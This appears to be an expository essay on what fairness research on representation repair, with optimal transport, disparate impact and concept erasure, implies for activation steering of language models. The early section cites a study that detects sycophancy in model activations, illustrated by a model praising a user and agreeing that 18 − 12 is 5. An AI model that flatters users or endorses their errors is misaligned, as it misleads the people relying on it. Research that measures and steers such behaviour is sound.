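# Side effects of removing or installing attributes by moving representations: what fairness research tells AI safety

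## What is moved when an attribute is removed or installed?

Algorithmic fairness, a branch of machine learning research, studies how automated decisions treat different groups of people. Some of its methods change the data rather than the decision rule, so that nobody can tell from the data which group a person belongs to. Researchers now make comparable changes to the numbers inside language models, the programs behind chatbots. Some of these changes remove a piece of information, such as an applicant's gender. Others make a behaviour more or less frequent, including unsafe behaviour. Such changes have side effects in both fields. Fairness researchers have studied theirs for longer, so their results are an obvious place to look for warnings, provided that the two kinds of change are alike enough.

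### Representations, attributes and dispositions

A representation is the list of numbers that a data set, or an inner layer of a model, uses to describe an input. For a job applicant, the list might hold a test score and a 1 or 0 for a high school diploma. An attribute is a property that someone can infer from the list, whether or not it has its own entry. For example, *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) begins with the court case *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The company used intelligence tests and diplomas in hiring, and both correlated with race. The US Supreme Court held that a hiring practice could be illegal because of its unequal results even if it did not explicitly use race.

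Deleting the race column achieves little, because a classifier (any program that sorts inputs into classes) can often reconstruct the missing attribute from the remaining columns. Feldman and colleagues based a test on this. If no classifier can recover the attribute from the remaining data, no hiring rule that uses only those data can favour one group, because the decisions of a rule that did so could be used to predict the attribute.

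A disposition is a model's tendency to behave in a certain way, such as a hiring model's tendency to pass women less often than men. As a rule of thumb, US regulators consider such a tendency serious when the disadvantaged group's selection rate is at most 80 percent of the other group's rate.

A language model's representation is far longer, and nobody chose its columns. The model handles text in small pieces called tokens, and at each token every layer passes the next a long list of numbers called an activation. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) looked in the activations for signs of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. In their example, a user believes that 18 − 12 is 5 and asks what the model thinks. The model replies that the user is brilliant and that the answer is 5. They counted agreement as sycophantic only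 if the same model gave the right answer to a neutral question, to exclude cases where it simply didn't know the answer.

The direction for the attribute is the average activation over responses that showed the behaviour minus the average over responses that did not. How far a new activation lies along that direction indicates whether the behaviour is present. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B-Instruct, agreement was separable from disagreement, but sincere agreement was not yet separable from sycophantic agreement. By layers 20 to 30, the separation between the two kinds of agreement was nearly perfect. An attribute can therefore be clearly represented in some layers of a network and missing from others.

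An attribute is a property of a single activation, so moving activations changes the model's disposition only to the extent that its behaviour depends on the part that moved. Experiments are needed to measure that dependence.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models screen résumés. Once the instructions included realistic details about the company, the models favoured Black over White candidates and female over male candidates, with interview rates differing by up to 12 percent. Membership in the alumni network of Morehouse College, a historically Black institution, could stand in for an explicit statement of race. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) reports advantages for the same groups and a penalty for disabled candidates, and traces these effects to the models'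 internal representations. Here the candidate's race is the attribute and the uneven interview rate is the disposition.

### Moving one distribution onto another

Feldman and colleagues illustrate their method with invented SAT scores. Women's scores have a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 100, and men's have a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 50. They want to give both groups the same distribution of scores while keeping each person's rank within their own group.

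A transport map is a rule that moves each point of one distribution so that the result follows another. For single numbers such as scores the cheapest map matches ranks. Write $F_s(x)$ for the share of group $s$ that scores at or below $x$, and $F_B^{-1}(t)$ for the score at rank $t$ in the common distribution. The map is then

$$T_s(x) = F_B^{-1}(F_s(x)).$$

The common distribution in the example has a mean of 475 and a standard deviation of 75, halfway between the groups in both respects. A man with 500 points stands two standard deviations above the men's mean, so he moves to two standard deviations above the common mean, which is 625. A woman with 750 points arrives at 625 as well. (Feldman and colleagues put these students at the 95th percentile. On an exact bell curve, two standard deviations above the mean is nearly the 98th.)

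This operation preserves the order of people within each group but not the distances between them. The map is $475 + 1.5\,(x - 400)$ for men and $475 + 0.75\,(x - 550)$ for women. Two men who were 40 points apart are now 60 apart, while two women who were 40 points apart are now 30 apart. The gaps change unintentionally, because the two groups had different spreads.

The Wasserstein distance measures how far the points have to travel. Let $\gamma$ be a plan that states how much of distribution $\mu$ goes from each place $x$ to each place $y$ so as to produce distribution $\nu$. The distance belongs to the best plan:

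$$W_2(\mu,\nu) = \Big(\min_{\gamma} \int \lVert x-y\rVert^2 \, d\gamma(x,y)\Big)^{1/2}.$$

The distance is a root-mean-square average, which weights long moves more heavily than short ones. Between the invented groups it is $\sqrt{150^2 + 50^2}$, or about 158 points, where 150 is the difference between the means and 50 the difference between the standard deviations. From either group to the common distribution it is half that, about 79. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) applies the same distance to language models, with one distribution of activations for refusing a request and another for complying. It treats the optimal map as the "least disruptive" way to turn one into the other.

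There are many distributions onto which one could move both groups. Giving everybody 475 points would hide sex perfectly and make the test worthless. del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, give a reason to prefer the barycenter, the distribution that lies closest to all the groups at once. If the groups make up shares $w_0$ and $w_1$ of the population, it is the distribution $\nu$ that minimises

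$$w_0 W_2^2(\mu_0,\nu) + w_1 W_2^2(\mu_1,\nu).$$

Their reason is that the upper limit on how much accuracy a classifier can lose shrinks as the points move less. For single numbers, the barycenter is easy to find by taking the weighted average of the groups' scores at every rank. Equal weights give the example's mean of 475 and standard deviation of 75. If men made up 80 percent of the test-takers, the mean would be 430 and the standard deviation 60, and women's scores would have to move much further than men's. Feldman and colleagues had used the median of the groups' scores at each rank. For two groups the midpoint is also a median, so the two methods agree when the weights are equal.

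None of this yet measures whether an observer can still tell the groups apart. For that purpose there is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1. Its definition resembles that of the Wasserstein distance, except that it counts how many points must move and ignores how far:

$$d_{TV}(\mu_0,\mu_1) = \min_{\gamma}\, \gamma(x \neq y).$$

del Barrio and colleagues tie it exactly to the success of the best possible classifier. Take the classifier's error rate within each group and average the two. The lowest average that any classifier can reach is

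$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - d_{TV}(\mu_0,\mu_1)\big).$$

For the invented scores, $d_{TV}$ is about 0.71, so the best guess of a student's sex from the score alone is wrong about 15 percent of the time. Once both groups follow the common distribution, $d_{TV}$ is 0 and the best guess is no better than a coin toss.

The two distances can be very different. Suppose every man scored exactly 500 and every woman exactly 501. The Wasserstein distance would be only one point, but the total variation distance would be 1, its maximum, because the score would identify sex without error. Fairness depends on the total variation distance, but that distance is hard to compute, so researchers mostly use the Wasserstein distance to move data and hope this also reduces the total variation distance.

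### Repair, concept erasure and steering

Fairness researchers call changing data in this way "repair". It alters the descriptions of people but leaves the recorded outcomes, such as who repaid a loan, unchanged. Total repair moves all groups onto one common distribution. Partial repair stops short of this to preserve some accuracy. Geometric repair moves every data point the same fraction of the way, so at one half, the man with a score of 500 gets 562.5. Random repair at one half gives him an equal chance of keeping 500 or receiving the full 625.

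Concept erasure changes representations, usually those produced by a language model, so that a chosen attribute can no longer be predicted from them, while keeping as much other information as possible. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) divides the methods into two families, linear and nonlinear. Linear methods are proven to work, but only against linear classifiers, which decide by a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation. A more flexible classifier may still find the attribute. Nonlinear methods are meant to work against every classifier, but the evidence that they do has mostly come from experiments.

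Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, to change its behaviour. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the engineer multiplies a fixed direction by a steering strength and adds it to the activations at one layer, at every token. The model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, do not change. Steering can install an attribute as well as suppress one. Removing sex from test scores moves two groups to a common point between them, whereas making a model more likely to refuse moves activations from one region towards another. Both move a distribution of representations. Simai and colleagues therefore list fairness repair among the forerunners of steering, and *One Vector or Many?* (2026) notes that adding the difference between two averages is itself an optimal transport map under certain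 conditions.

### Whether the next model can adapt

A changed representation goes to a downstream model, which may be a separate classifier or the later layers of the same network. Whether that model is trained anew on the changed representation matters a great deal. In fairness work, it usually is. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), a paper on erasing attributes by matching densities, treats training new classifiers on erased representations as a direct application of the method. But when someone steers a running language model, the later layers were trained on unaltered activations and are not retrained.

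*LEACE* (2023), which introduced a method of linear erasure, tests both arrangements in one experiment. A classifier predicted people's professions from short biographies, using representations from BERT, an early language model. The experiment measured bias as the gap between men and women in how often the classifier correctly identified their profession.

| Classifier and representation | Accuracy | Gender gap |
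|---|---|---|
| Original representation | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| Gender erased, classifier unchanged | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| Gender erased, classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Refitting the classifier recovered some of the lost accuracy but also brought back about two thirds of the bias that erasure had removed. A likely reason is that the method gives men and women the same average representation over the whole data set, while the gap compares men and women within the same profession, whose averages can still differ. Refitting allowed the classifier to use those differences, which it had not learned to do before.

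Retraining is thus the harder test of whether an attribute is gone. *Deep Fair Learning* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) explains that representations pass this test if they follow exactly the same distribution in every group, because any later model that uses only those representations then treats the groups alike, however it is trained. With limited data, some dependence on the attribute nearly always remains.

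A different risk with a fixed model is that the altered activations may be unlike any that occurred in training. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows with simple geometry how easily this happens. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$. Combining the horizontal position of the disc's rightmost point with the vertical position of its topmost point gives a new point $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, which is outside the disc even though each coordinate is within its normal range.

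Moving an activation outside its natural range does no harm if the later layers don't respond to the direction of the change. It can do harm if the new activation triggers computations that are normally dormant, some of which may show up only on other inputs. Karvonen and Marks found, for example, that deleting the race and gender directions outright left some models, including Gemma-3, unable to give valid answers. They therefore set each activation to the midpoint between the groups along those directions, which is more like moving the groups to a barycenter than deleting the directions. The side effects that fairness researchers measured after retraining may well be smaller than those of making the same change to a fixed network.

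### Three findings from fairness research

The best-established finding is that removing an attribute loses information. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes, 2020) calls the resulting rise in the lowest achievable prediction error the "price for fairness". Some of that loss is unavoidable because the attribute overlaps with the useful information, and any method that removes the attribute completely must destroy the overlapping information. The rest is excess damage caused by the particular method.

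Repair also damages things other than accuracy. The damage is mild when it stretches or squeezes the gaps between test scores, but one of the partial repairs that Feldman and colleagues propose can reverse the order of two applicants from the same group. Steering has similar side effects. Ong and colleagues cite work in which making a model more concise also made it seem less expert.

Partial repair strikes a different balance between accuracy and fairness than total repair does, and that balance depends on how the partial repair is done. Moving everyone halfway and moving half the people all the way are both half repairs, but they give an observer very different chances of guessing who belongs to which group.

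## What does total repair cost in accuracy?

Total repair hides an attribute by giving every group the same distribution, which also removes some information that would have helped to predict outcomes. How much accuracy this loses depends on the data, the repair method and whether the classifier can adapt. del Barrio and colleagues derived a general upper limit on the loss. In experiments, Feldman and colleagues trained new classifiers on repaired data, while del Barrio and colleagues tested existing classifiers on repaired data without retraining them.

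### Repairing one column and repairing whole records

For a single column of numbers, total repair replaces each person's value with the value at the same rank in the common distribution. Ranking requires an order, so Feldman and colleagues dropped every column of unordered categories and turned ordered categories into whole numbers. Because groups differ in size, people from different groups seldom have exactly the same rank, so they divided each group into as many rank brackets as the smallest group had members. They took the median value in each bracket, then used the median of those values across the groups as the repaired value for everyone in the matching brackets.

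They repaired each column separately, which can leave the attribute fully readable. Suppose half of women score high in both reading and mathematics and the other half score low in both, while half of men score high only in reading and the other half only in mathematics. Each test then has the same distribution for both sexes, so repairing the columns separately changes nothing, and anyone who sees both of a person's scores can still tell their sex every time.

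Moving whole records avoids this problem. Records with several columns have no single ranking, so an optimal transport plan matches people in one group with people in the other so as to minimize the total squared distance between their records. Both records in a matched pair are then moved to a point between them. If women make up a third of the data, that point lies two thirds of the way from the woman's record to the man's. Together these points form the barycenter. del Barrio and colleagues find the plan by solving a linear program whose unknowns are the amounts that each person in one group sends to each person in the other.

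The column-by-column method is still in use. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of fact sheets on methods for reducing bias, lists it as part of the software toolkit AIF360. The AIF360 version accepts only attributes with two values.

### Disparate impact and the balanced error rate

The disparate impact of a decision rule is the disadvantaged group's rate of positive outcomes, $a$, divided by the other group's rate, $b$. A value of 1 means equal rates, and lower values mean larger disparities. Regulators use 0.8 as a rule-of-thumb threshold. In the invented SAT example, with a pass mark of 500, about 69 percent of women and about 2 percent of men pass, so the disparate impact is 0.03. After total repair, 37 percent of each group pass and the disparate impact is 1.

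When someone guesses which of two groups each person belongs to, the balanced error rate is the average of the error rates for the two groups. By this measure, always guessing the larger group is no better than chance. If 80 percent of the test-takers were men, guessing "man" every time would be wrong for only 20 percent of people, but the balanced error rate would be 50 percent, the average of 0 percent for men and 100 percent for women.

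Decisions themselves give away the group. Someone who guesses "woman" for everybody who passes and "man" for everybody who fails has a balanced error rate of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1-(b-a)\big),$$

which is about 17 percent in the example. With the actual scores, the best possible guesser gets this down to about 15 percent, which is half of one minus the total variation distance. The proof of that formula is short. The best guesser names whichever group is more common, relative to its size, among people with the observed data. Such a guesser errs only where the two distributions overlap, and the balanced error rate is half the area of the overlap. The total variation distance is one minus that area.

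It follows that no rule can pull the two groups' success rates further apart than $d_{TV}$, and hence that

$$\frac{a}{b} \;\ge\; \frac{a}{a+d_{TV}}.$$

Guaranteeing a disparate impact of at least 0.8 requires $d_{TV}$ to be at most a quarter of $a$. If 40 percent of the disadvantaged group succeed, a distance of 0.1 is small enough. If only 4 percent succeed, the distance can be at most 0.01, so the repair must be nearly perfect when benefits are scarce. On three data sets, Feldman and colleagues found that when the group was hard enough to guess, the disparate impact of their trained classifiers never fell far below 0.8. Total repair brings $d_{TV}$ to zero, so every rule that uses only the repaired data has a disparate impact of exactly 1.

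### An upper limit on the loss

How much accuracy does this guarantee cost? del Barrio and colleagues compare two error rates. One is the lowest that any classifier can reach with the repaired data. The other is the lowest that any classifier can reach with the original data and the group label as well. Write $\Delta$ for the difference, $\nu$ for the common distribution and $w_s$ for the share of group $s$ in the population. Their theorem is

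$$\Delta \;\le\; 2\sqrt{2}\,K\,\Big(\sum_{s} w_s\,W_2^2(\mu_s,\nu)\Big)^{1/2}.$$

Let $\eta_s(x)$ be the chance of a positive outcome for a member of group $s$ with data $x$. The theorem assumes that this chance varies smoothly with the data. For two members of the same group, it can differ by at most $K$ times the distance between their data, so people with similar data must have similar chances. A law that bars loans to anyone under 18 breaks this assumption, because the chance of getting a loan jumps on a person's 18th birthday.

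The proof imagines that the best original rule stays in use after the points have moved. Its prediction for a person changes only if the move carries that person's chance of success across one half. In that case the chance was no further from one half than the amount by which it changed. A wrong call on somebody whose chance is close to one half costs little, since the outcome was nearly a coin toss anyway. The added error is therefore at most twice the average change in the chances, and smoothness limits that change to $K$ times the distance moved. (The factor $\sqrt{2}$ is not needed. The average distance is never larger than the root-mean-square distance, and using that fact directly gives the same bound without it.)

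Everything on the right-hand side except the distances is fixed, so the barycenter makes the bound as small as possible. For two groups the result is

$$\Delta \;\le\; 2\sqrt{2}\,K\sqrt{w_0w_1}\;W_2(\mu_0,\mu_1).$$

(The 2018 paper's last line is different and does not follow from its own definitions.) Suppose a student's chance of finishing college rises by at most 0.1 percentage points per SAT point. If the groups are the same size, moving both to the barycenter could then add at most 22 percentage points of error. Moving only the men, onto the women's distribution, would raise the limit to 32 percentage points.

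The theorem's bound covers the accuracy lost by moving people's data, but it can leave out the accuracy lost by withholding their group. The best rule for the original data may treat two people with identical data differently because they belong to different groups, and a classifier that receives only repaired data cannot do that. For example, men and women could have exactly the same distribution of scores, while every man succeeds and every woman fails. The repair would move nothing, so the bound would be zero. A classifier that receives each person's sex could make no mistakes, but one that receives only the scores would misclassify at least as many people as there are in the smaller group. The bound holds if the chance of success depends on the data alone, or if the classifier still receives the group label, which would defeat the purpose of the repair.

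Even where it holds, the bound is weak evidence for the barycenter, because the target with the lowest upper limit on loss may not have the lowest loss. Suppose a bank's records included shoe size. Men's and women's shoe sizes differ a lot, so repairing that column would add much to the distance and raise the bound. But the repair would cause no actual loss, because shoe size has nothing to do with repaying loans. Del Barrio and colleagues acknowledge that their bound "only provides some guidelines" for choosing a target, and in their 2020 review they described a lower bound for classification as an unsolved problem.

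Zehlike, Hacker and Wiedemann (2020), in *Matching Code and Law*, prove that among all ways of giving the groups one common distribution, the best for the decision-maker is to move them to the barycenter using the maps that move scores the least. But they define the decision-maker's benefit as minus the average squared distance moved, which makes the result true almost by definition. They justify this definition by arguing that scores lose value at an increasing rate as they move away from the truth. This may be reasonable for credit scores, but it is an assumption about users and does not concern the number of wrong predictions.

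That number depends on people's chances of success rather than on their raw data. In *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*, Xian, Yin and Zhao (2022) derived the lowest error rate possible for a classifier that knows each person's group and must select the same fraction of every group. Their answer also involves a barycenter, but of the groups' distributions of $\eta$. They note that the extra error can be zero even when these distributions differ. If every woman had a 60 percent chance of repaying a loan and every man a 90 percent chance, the most accurate rule would predict repayment for everybody, so requiring equal selection rates would add no error.

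### Classifiers trained on repaired data

Feldman and colleagues tested total repair on two standard data sets. Adult Income describes 48,842 people, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The protected attribute was sex. German Credit labels 1,000 people as good or bad credit risks. Its protected attribute was age, split at 25 because earlier work had found the most discrimination at that cutoff. The classifier was a linear support vector machine, which draws a straight boundary between the two outcomes.

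They measured success as utility, which is one minus the balanced error rate. This time the error is in predicting the outcome, such as income, not in guessing the group. Coin tosses would achieve a utility of 50 percent.

On Adult Income, total repair lowered utility from about 74 to about 72 percent. On German Credit, utility fell from about 72 to 50 percent, which made the classifier useless. Feldman and colleagues suspect that the loss on German Credit is inherent in the data, partly because other fairness methods showed a similar decline.

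That explanation is hard to accept in full. In each column, the repair preserves each person's rank within their age group, so a column that helped to tell good risks from bad among people over 25 should still help afterward. Accuracy would have to fall to chance only if the records contained no information about credit beyond a person's age group, which seems unlikely for records with 20 attributes.

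The small sample is another possible cause. The smaller age group determines the number of rank brackets, so the repair blurs distinctions within the larger group. Columns with few distinct values add to the problem, because people with tied values have no true rank. Zehlike and colleagues warn that their related method works poorly for groups that are small or vary little. The German Credit result also comes from a single random split of the data, with about 333 people in the test set.

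Researchers disagree about how much a single split matters. Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018), in *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, found that the results of fairness methods were sensitive to which people ended up in the training set. *FairPrep* (2019) attributes much of the variation in earlier studies to classifiers whose settings weren't tuned. That criticism applies less to Feldman and colleagues, who tried 13 values for their classifier's main setting. *Through the Data Management Lens* (2021) reports that most methods gave stable results across ten random splits of Adult Income, with similar findings on other data sets. These studies don't show that the German Credit result was a fluke, but that result is weak evidence for a general claim that total repair can remove all useful information. The Adult Income figure is more trustworthy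 because it comes from a much larger sample.

Feldman and colleagues also repaired Adult Income for sex and race together, by treating white men, white women, non-white men and non-white women as four groups. The accuracy loss was close to the larger of the losses from the two separate repairs, rather than their sum. They attribute this to the size of the data set, which left enough people in every subgroup. Their fairness figure for this test averages the disparate impact of three groups relative to white men, so good results for two groups could mask a poor result for the third.

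The recorded outcomes may be flawed too. Feldman and colleagues note that a drop in accuracy may even be desirable if the classifier had been accurate because it reproduced past discrimination. By this reasoning, part of the two-point drop on Adult Income might be desirable, but the experiment cannot show how much, because it compares predictions only with recorded incomes.

### Fixed classifiers given repaired data

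del Barrio and colleagues used 29,825 people from Adult Income and five numerical columns: age, education, capital gains, capital losses and weekly working hours. They trained two classifiers on the unrepaired records of 27,325 people. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the columns into a probability. A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees, each of which sorts people by a series of questions such as whether they are over 40. Then they repaired the records of the remaining 2,500 people and gave them to the same two classifiers, without any retraining. A steered language model is in much the same position.

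Three repair procedures differ in how they handle groups of unequal size. In a small example, one group has four members and the other has seven. Each member carries an equal share of their group's weight, which is a quarter in the first group and a seventh in the second. The first person in the group of four therefore has too much weight for one partner, so the matching plan pairs four sevenths of that person's weight with one member of the other group and three sevenths with another.

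Procedure A moves the person to the weighted average of the two meeting points. This yields four repaired points for one group and seven for the other. The two sets differ, so some trace of the attribute survives. Procedure B splits the person into two weighted copies, one at each meeting point. Both groups then consist of the same ten points with the same weights, so nothing distinguishes them. Procedure C is the column-by-column repair of Feldman and colleagues.

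| Repair of the test data | Error, logistic regression | Disparate impact | Error, random forest | Disparate impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2064 | 0.496 | 0.168 | 0.484 |
| A (average) | 0.218 | 0.937 | 0.2272 | 1.1 |
| B (split) | 0.2077 | 1 | 0.2045 | 1 |
| C (by column) | 0.2132 | 0.94 | 0.2152 | 1.091 |

Procedure B had the lowest error with both classifiers. It was also the only one to equalise the selection rates exactly, but it does so by construction. The 95 percent confidence intervals for the other two procedures also include a disparate impact of 1, so a sample of 2,500 people is too small to show that A and C leave the rates unequal. B's accuracy advantage is clearer for the random forest than for logistic regression, where it beat A by about one percentage point.

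Procedure B has a lower error, probably because procedure A's averaging removes variation from the data. If a woman's record matches partly with a man who has no capital gains and partly with one who has large gains, procedure A gives her a figure in between, while procedure B creates a separate record for each match. But the classifier may then predict a high income for one of her records and a low income for another. A bank that had to make a single decision would need a further rule, such as picking one of the records at random.

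Under procedure B, the error rate of logistic regression rose from 0.2064 to 0.2077. That is about three more mistakes among 2,500 people, far too few to distinguish from chance. The random forest made about 91 more mistakes. Its error rate was 3.8 percentage points lower than that of logistic regression before the repair, but only 0.3 points lower afterwards. Under procedures A and C, the random forest had the higher error rate after the repair.

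The more flexible classifier, the forest, may have lost more accuracy because it relied on finer patterns associated with sex, which any complete removal of the attribute would also have removed. The table offers little evidence for this. Both classifiers started with almost the same disparate impact, so the forest's predictions differed between men and women about as much as those of logistic regression. But disparate impact compares only selection rates, a crude measure that could miss such patterns.

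The forest may instead have lost accuracy because the repaired records were unlike those it was trained on. Most people in Adult Income have no capital gains, and a few have large ones. Mixing two people's records produces small gains that hardly anyone in the training data had. Logistic regression responds to a small change in a column with a small change in probability. A forest uses thresholds, so a small change can push a person across several of them at once and change the prediction. The smoothness assumption would then fail for the classifier rather than for the real chances of success. In that case the loss would be excess damage, and retraining could undo at least part of it.

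Retraining the forest on repaired records would help decide between these explanations. If the error returned to about 0.168, unfamiliar records caused the increase. If it stayed near 0.2045, the repair had probably removed the information. del Barrio and colleagues do not report this test, and Feldman and colleagues' results cannot replace it, because they used a linear classifier, different columns and balanced error rates. The experiment with fixed classifiers does not test the theoretical bound either, since the bound concerns the best classifier for the repaired data.

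When retraining is impossible, one can fit the repair to the classifier instead. In *Repairing without Retraining*, Wang, Ustun and Calmon (2019) alter only the disadvantaged group's data, searching for the distribution that makes a given classifier's results most equal. They report that this reduced disparities on real data without a significant drop in accuracy. They also construct an example in which matching the groups' distributions increases a disparity. In it, people with the same data have different chances of success depending on their group, and the classifier's false positive rates differ by 25.1 percentage points between groups. Giving the disadvantaged group the other group's distribution widens this gap to 43.6 points, even though the classifier then selects both groups at the same rate. A distribution chosen for that classifier eliminates the gap.

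## Is partial repair a better bargain than total repair?

Total repair caused the random forest of del Barrio and colleagues to make about 91 more mistakes on 2,500 people, and it left the German Credit classifier of Feldman and colleagues no better than a coin toss. Anyone who finds such losses too high can move the data only part of the way. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the aim. The first steps narrow the gap between the groups' predictions with little loss of accuracy, but even a 95 percent repair can leave the attribute as easy to guess as before.

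### Two ways of going part of the way

Write $T_s$ for the map that repairs group $s$ completely, and $\lambda$ for the amount of repair, from 0 for none to 1 for total repair. Geometric repair, which Feldman and colleagues introduced, moves everyone by the same fraction:

$$x \;\mapsto\; (1-\lambda)\,x+\lambda\,T_s(x).$$

Random repair is del Barrio and colleagues' alternative. It draws a number $B$ for each person, which is 1 with probability $\lambda$ and 0 otherwise, and then applies

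$$x \;\mapsto\; (1-B)\,x+B\,T_s(x).$$

At the same $\lambda$, the two methods disturb the data by different amounts. Halving the length of every move divides the squared movement by four, whereas moving only half of the people divides it by two. In general, geometric repair causes a fraction $\lambda^2$ of the mean squared movement of total repair, and random repair causes a fraction $\lambda$. (Engineers face a similar choice when they steer a language model, between a low steering strength on every input and a high one on selected inputs.)

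Feldman and colleagues also tried a version that interpolates between ranks instead of values. They conjectured but did not prove that its fairness rises steadily with $\lambda$. In their experiments, it gave about the same accuracy and disparate impact as geometric repair.

### Why the first steps are cheap

The mathematical case for stopping early comes from Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression*. They study predictions of a number, such as a salary, rather than yes-or-no decisions. Let $f^*$ be the most accurate predictor, which may use each person's group. The cost $R(f)$ of any other predictor is the average squared difference between its predictions and those of $f^*$. This is also its extra mean squared error. Its unfairness is

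$$U(f)=\min_{\nu}\sum_s w_s\,W_2^2(\mu_s^f,\nu),$$

where $\mu_s^f$ is the distribution of its predictions in group $s$. Unfairness here therefore means a squared Wasserstein distance, averaged over the groups, from each group's predictions to the barycenter.

The cheapest completely fair predictor, $f_0$, moves the predictions of $f^*$ to that barycenter, so its cost equals the original unfairness. Now suppose that a fraction $\alpha$ of the unfairness may remain. Chzhen and Schreuder prove that the best predictor is then a mixture of the two extremes,

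$$f_\alpha=\sqrt{\alpha}\,f^*+(1-\sqrt{\alpha})\,f_0,$$

and that its cost is

$$R(f_\alpha)=(1-\sqrt{\alpha})^2\,R(f_0).$$

This is geometric repair applied to predictions instead of data, with $\lambda=1-\sqrt{\alpha}$. Halving the unfairness adds about 8.6 percent as much error as eliminating it (the paper's figure is around 8.5 percent).

Partial repair has a small side effect relative to its benefit because both are measured by squared distances. If every prediction moves 29 percent of the way to the barycenter, the square of each change is only about 0.086 times what it would be under total repair. The groups' distance from the barycenter shrinks to 71 percent of what it was, so its square falls to about one half.

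No other predictor can do better. Suppose we move the predictions from $f^*$ to some partly fair predictor, and then from there to that predictor's own barycenter. All groups end on one common distribution, and the shortest distance from $f^*$ to any such endpoint is $V=\sqrt{U(f^*)}$, so the two stages together must cover at least $V$. The second stage covers at most $\sqrt{\alpha}\,V$, so the first must cover at least $(1-\sqrt{\alpha})\,V$. Squaring this gives the minimum squared distance from $f^*$, $(1-\sqrt{\alpha})^2\,V^2$.

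Removing the last 1 percent of the unfairness causes 19 percent of the loss that comes with total fairness.

This result sounds better than it is, because few people think of unfairness as a squared distance. Take the invented SAT scores again, with groups of equal size, and treat them as predictions. Halving the unfairness only reduces the gap between the groups' means from 150 points to 106, and the best guess of a student's sex is still wrong only about 23 percent of the time, up from 15 percent. Closing half of the 150-point gap takes $\lambda=0.5$ and adds 25 percent of the prediction error that total repair would add. That is still less than half, but it is more than halving the unfairness adds.

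Xu and Strohmer (2022), in *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier*, describe the same trade-off without the squares. A Pareto frontier consists of the choices that nobody can improve in one respect without making them worse in another. Here the two respects are the loss $L$, which is the square root of the cost above, and the disparity $D$, which is the root-mean-square Wasserstein distance between the predictions for two randomly chosen groups. Xu and Strohmer prove that every predictor satisfies

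$$L+\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,D\;\ge\;V,$$

with equality only for predictors that move all groups the same fraction of the way to the barycenter. The frontier is therefore a straight line. Moving a fraction $t$ of the way gives a loss of $tV$ and leaves a fraction $1-t$ of the disparity, so removing half of the disparity costs half of the full loss.

The two results agree, since squaring both the loss and the unfairness turns the straight line into Chzhen and Schreuder's curve. The advantage of partial repair therefore depends on the choice of scale. Squaring the loss is well justified, because large errors in a salary or a credit score often do disproportionate harm. It is harder to justify squaring the unfairness, which makes a gap of 100 points between two groups count as four times as unfair as a gap of 50.

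Both results also assume that the best predictor is available, but in practice someone has to estimate it from data, which introduces error. Chzhen and Schreuder prove that the error is then at least the larger of the ordinary estimation error and $(1-\sqrt{\alpha})^2\,U(f^*)$. For one type of linear model, they also construct a predictor that reaches this limit up to a constant factor. With little data, the error added by a modest repair may therefore be small compared with the estimation error that would have occurred anyway.

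Neither result covers the number of wrong yes-or-no decisions, which depends on how many people are close to the cut-off.

### Close together but still distinguishable

Chzhen and Schreuder have no comparable formula for total variation distance, because it ignores how far predictions move, while squared error depends on it. They regard this insensitivity to size as a weakness of total variation. If an employer multiplied every predicted salary by ten, the gap between the groups would also grow tenfold, but the total variation distance would stay the same. This is a fair objection if the size of salary gaps matters, but a measure of how well an attribute is hidden should stay the same, because rescaling does nothing to hide it.

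They do prove an indirect link for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which here is the largest difference between a group's pass rate and the overall pass rate at any cut-off. The sum of these distances over the groups is at most a constant times the fourth root of the unfairness. Halving this upper limit therefore requires cutting the unfairness to one sixteenth, which loses 56 percent as much accuracy as total fairness would. This assumes that the constant stays the same, but the constant depends on how concentrated the predictions are.

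del Barrio and colleagues constructed an example in which geometric repair fails badly. One group's values are spread evenly between $K$ and $K+1$, the other's between $-K-1$ and $-K$. With groups of equal size, total repair moves both onto the interval from $-\tfrac12$ to $\tfrac12$. Geometric repair slides the two intervals towards each other without changing their widths, and the total variation distance that remains is

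$$d_{TV}=\min\big(1,\;(1-\lambda)(2K+1)\big).$$

The intervals begin to overlap only when $\lambda$ exceeds $2K/(2K+1)$. Up to that point, an observer can identify everyone's group without error.

For $K=10$, the threshold is just over 95 percent. At $\lambda=0.95$, one group occupies the interval from 0.025 to 1.025 and the other the interval from −1.025 to −0.025, so the sign of the number still reveals the group. This repair removes 99.75 percent of the unfairness by Chzhen and Schreuder's measure, at 90 percent of the full cost, but none of it by the total variation measure. The threshold approaches 100 percent as $K$ grows.

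A new model trained on these data could undo the repair. Partial geometric repair is reversible within each group, and the group can still be identified from these data. A sufficiently flexible model could therefore infer the group, reverse the shift and predict as well as if it had the original values and the group label. Retraining would then remove both the accuracy loss and the fairness gain. A fixed model would not adapt, so the repair could change its decisions a great deal even though the attribute is still perfectly readable.

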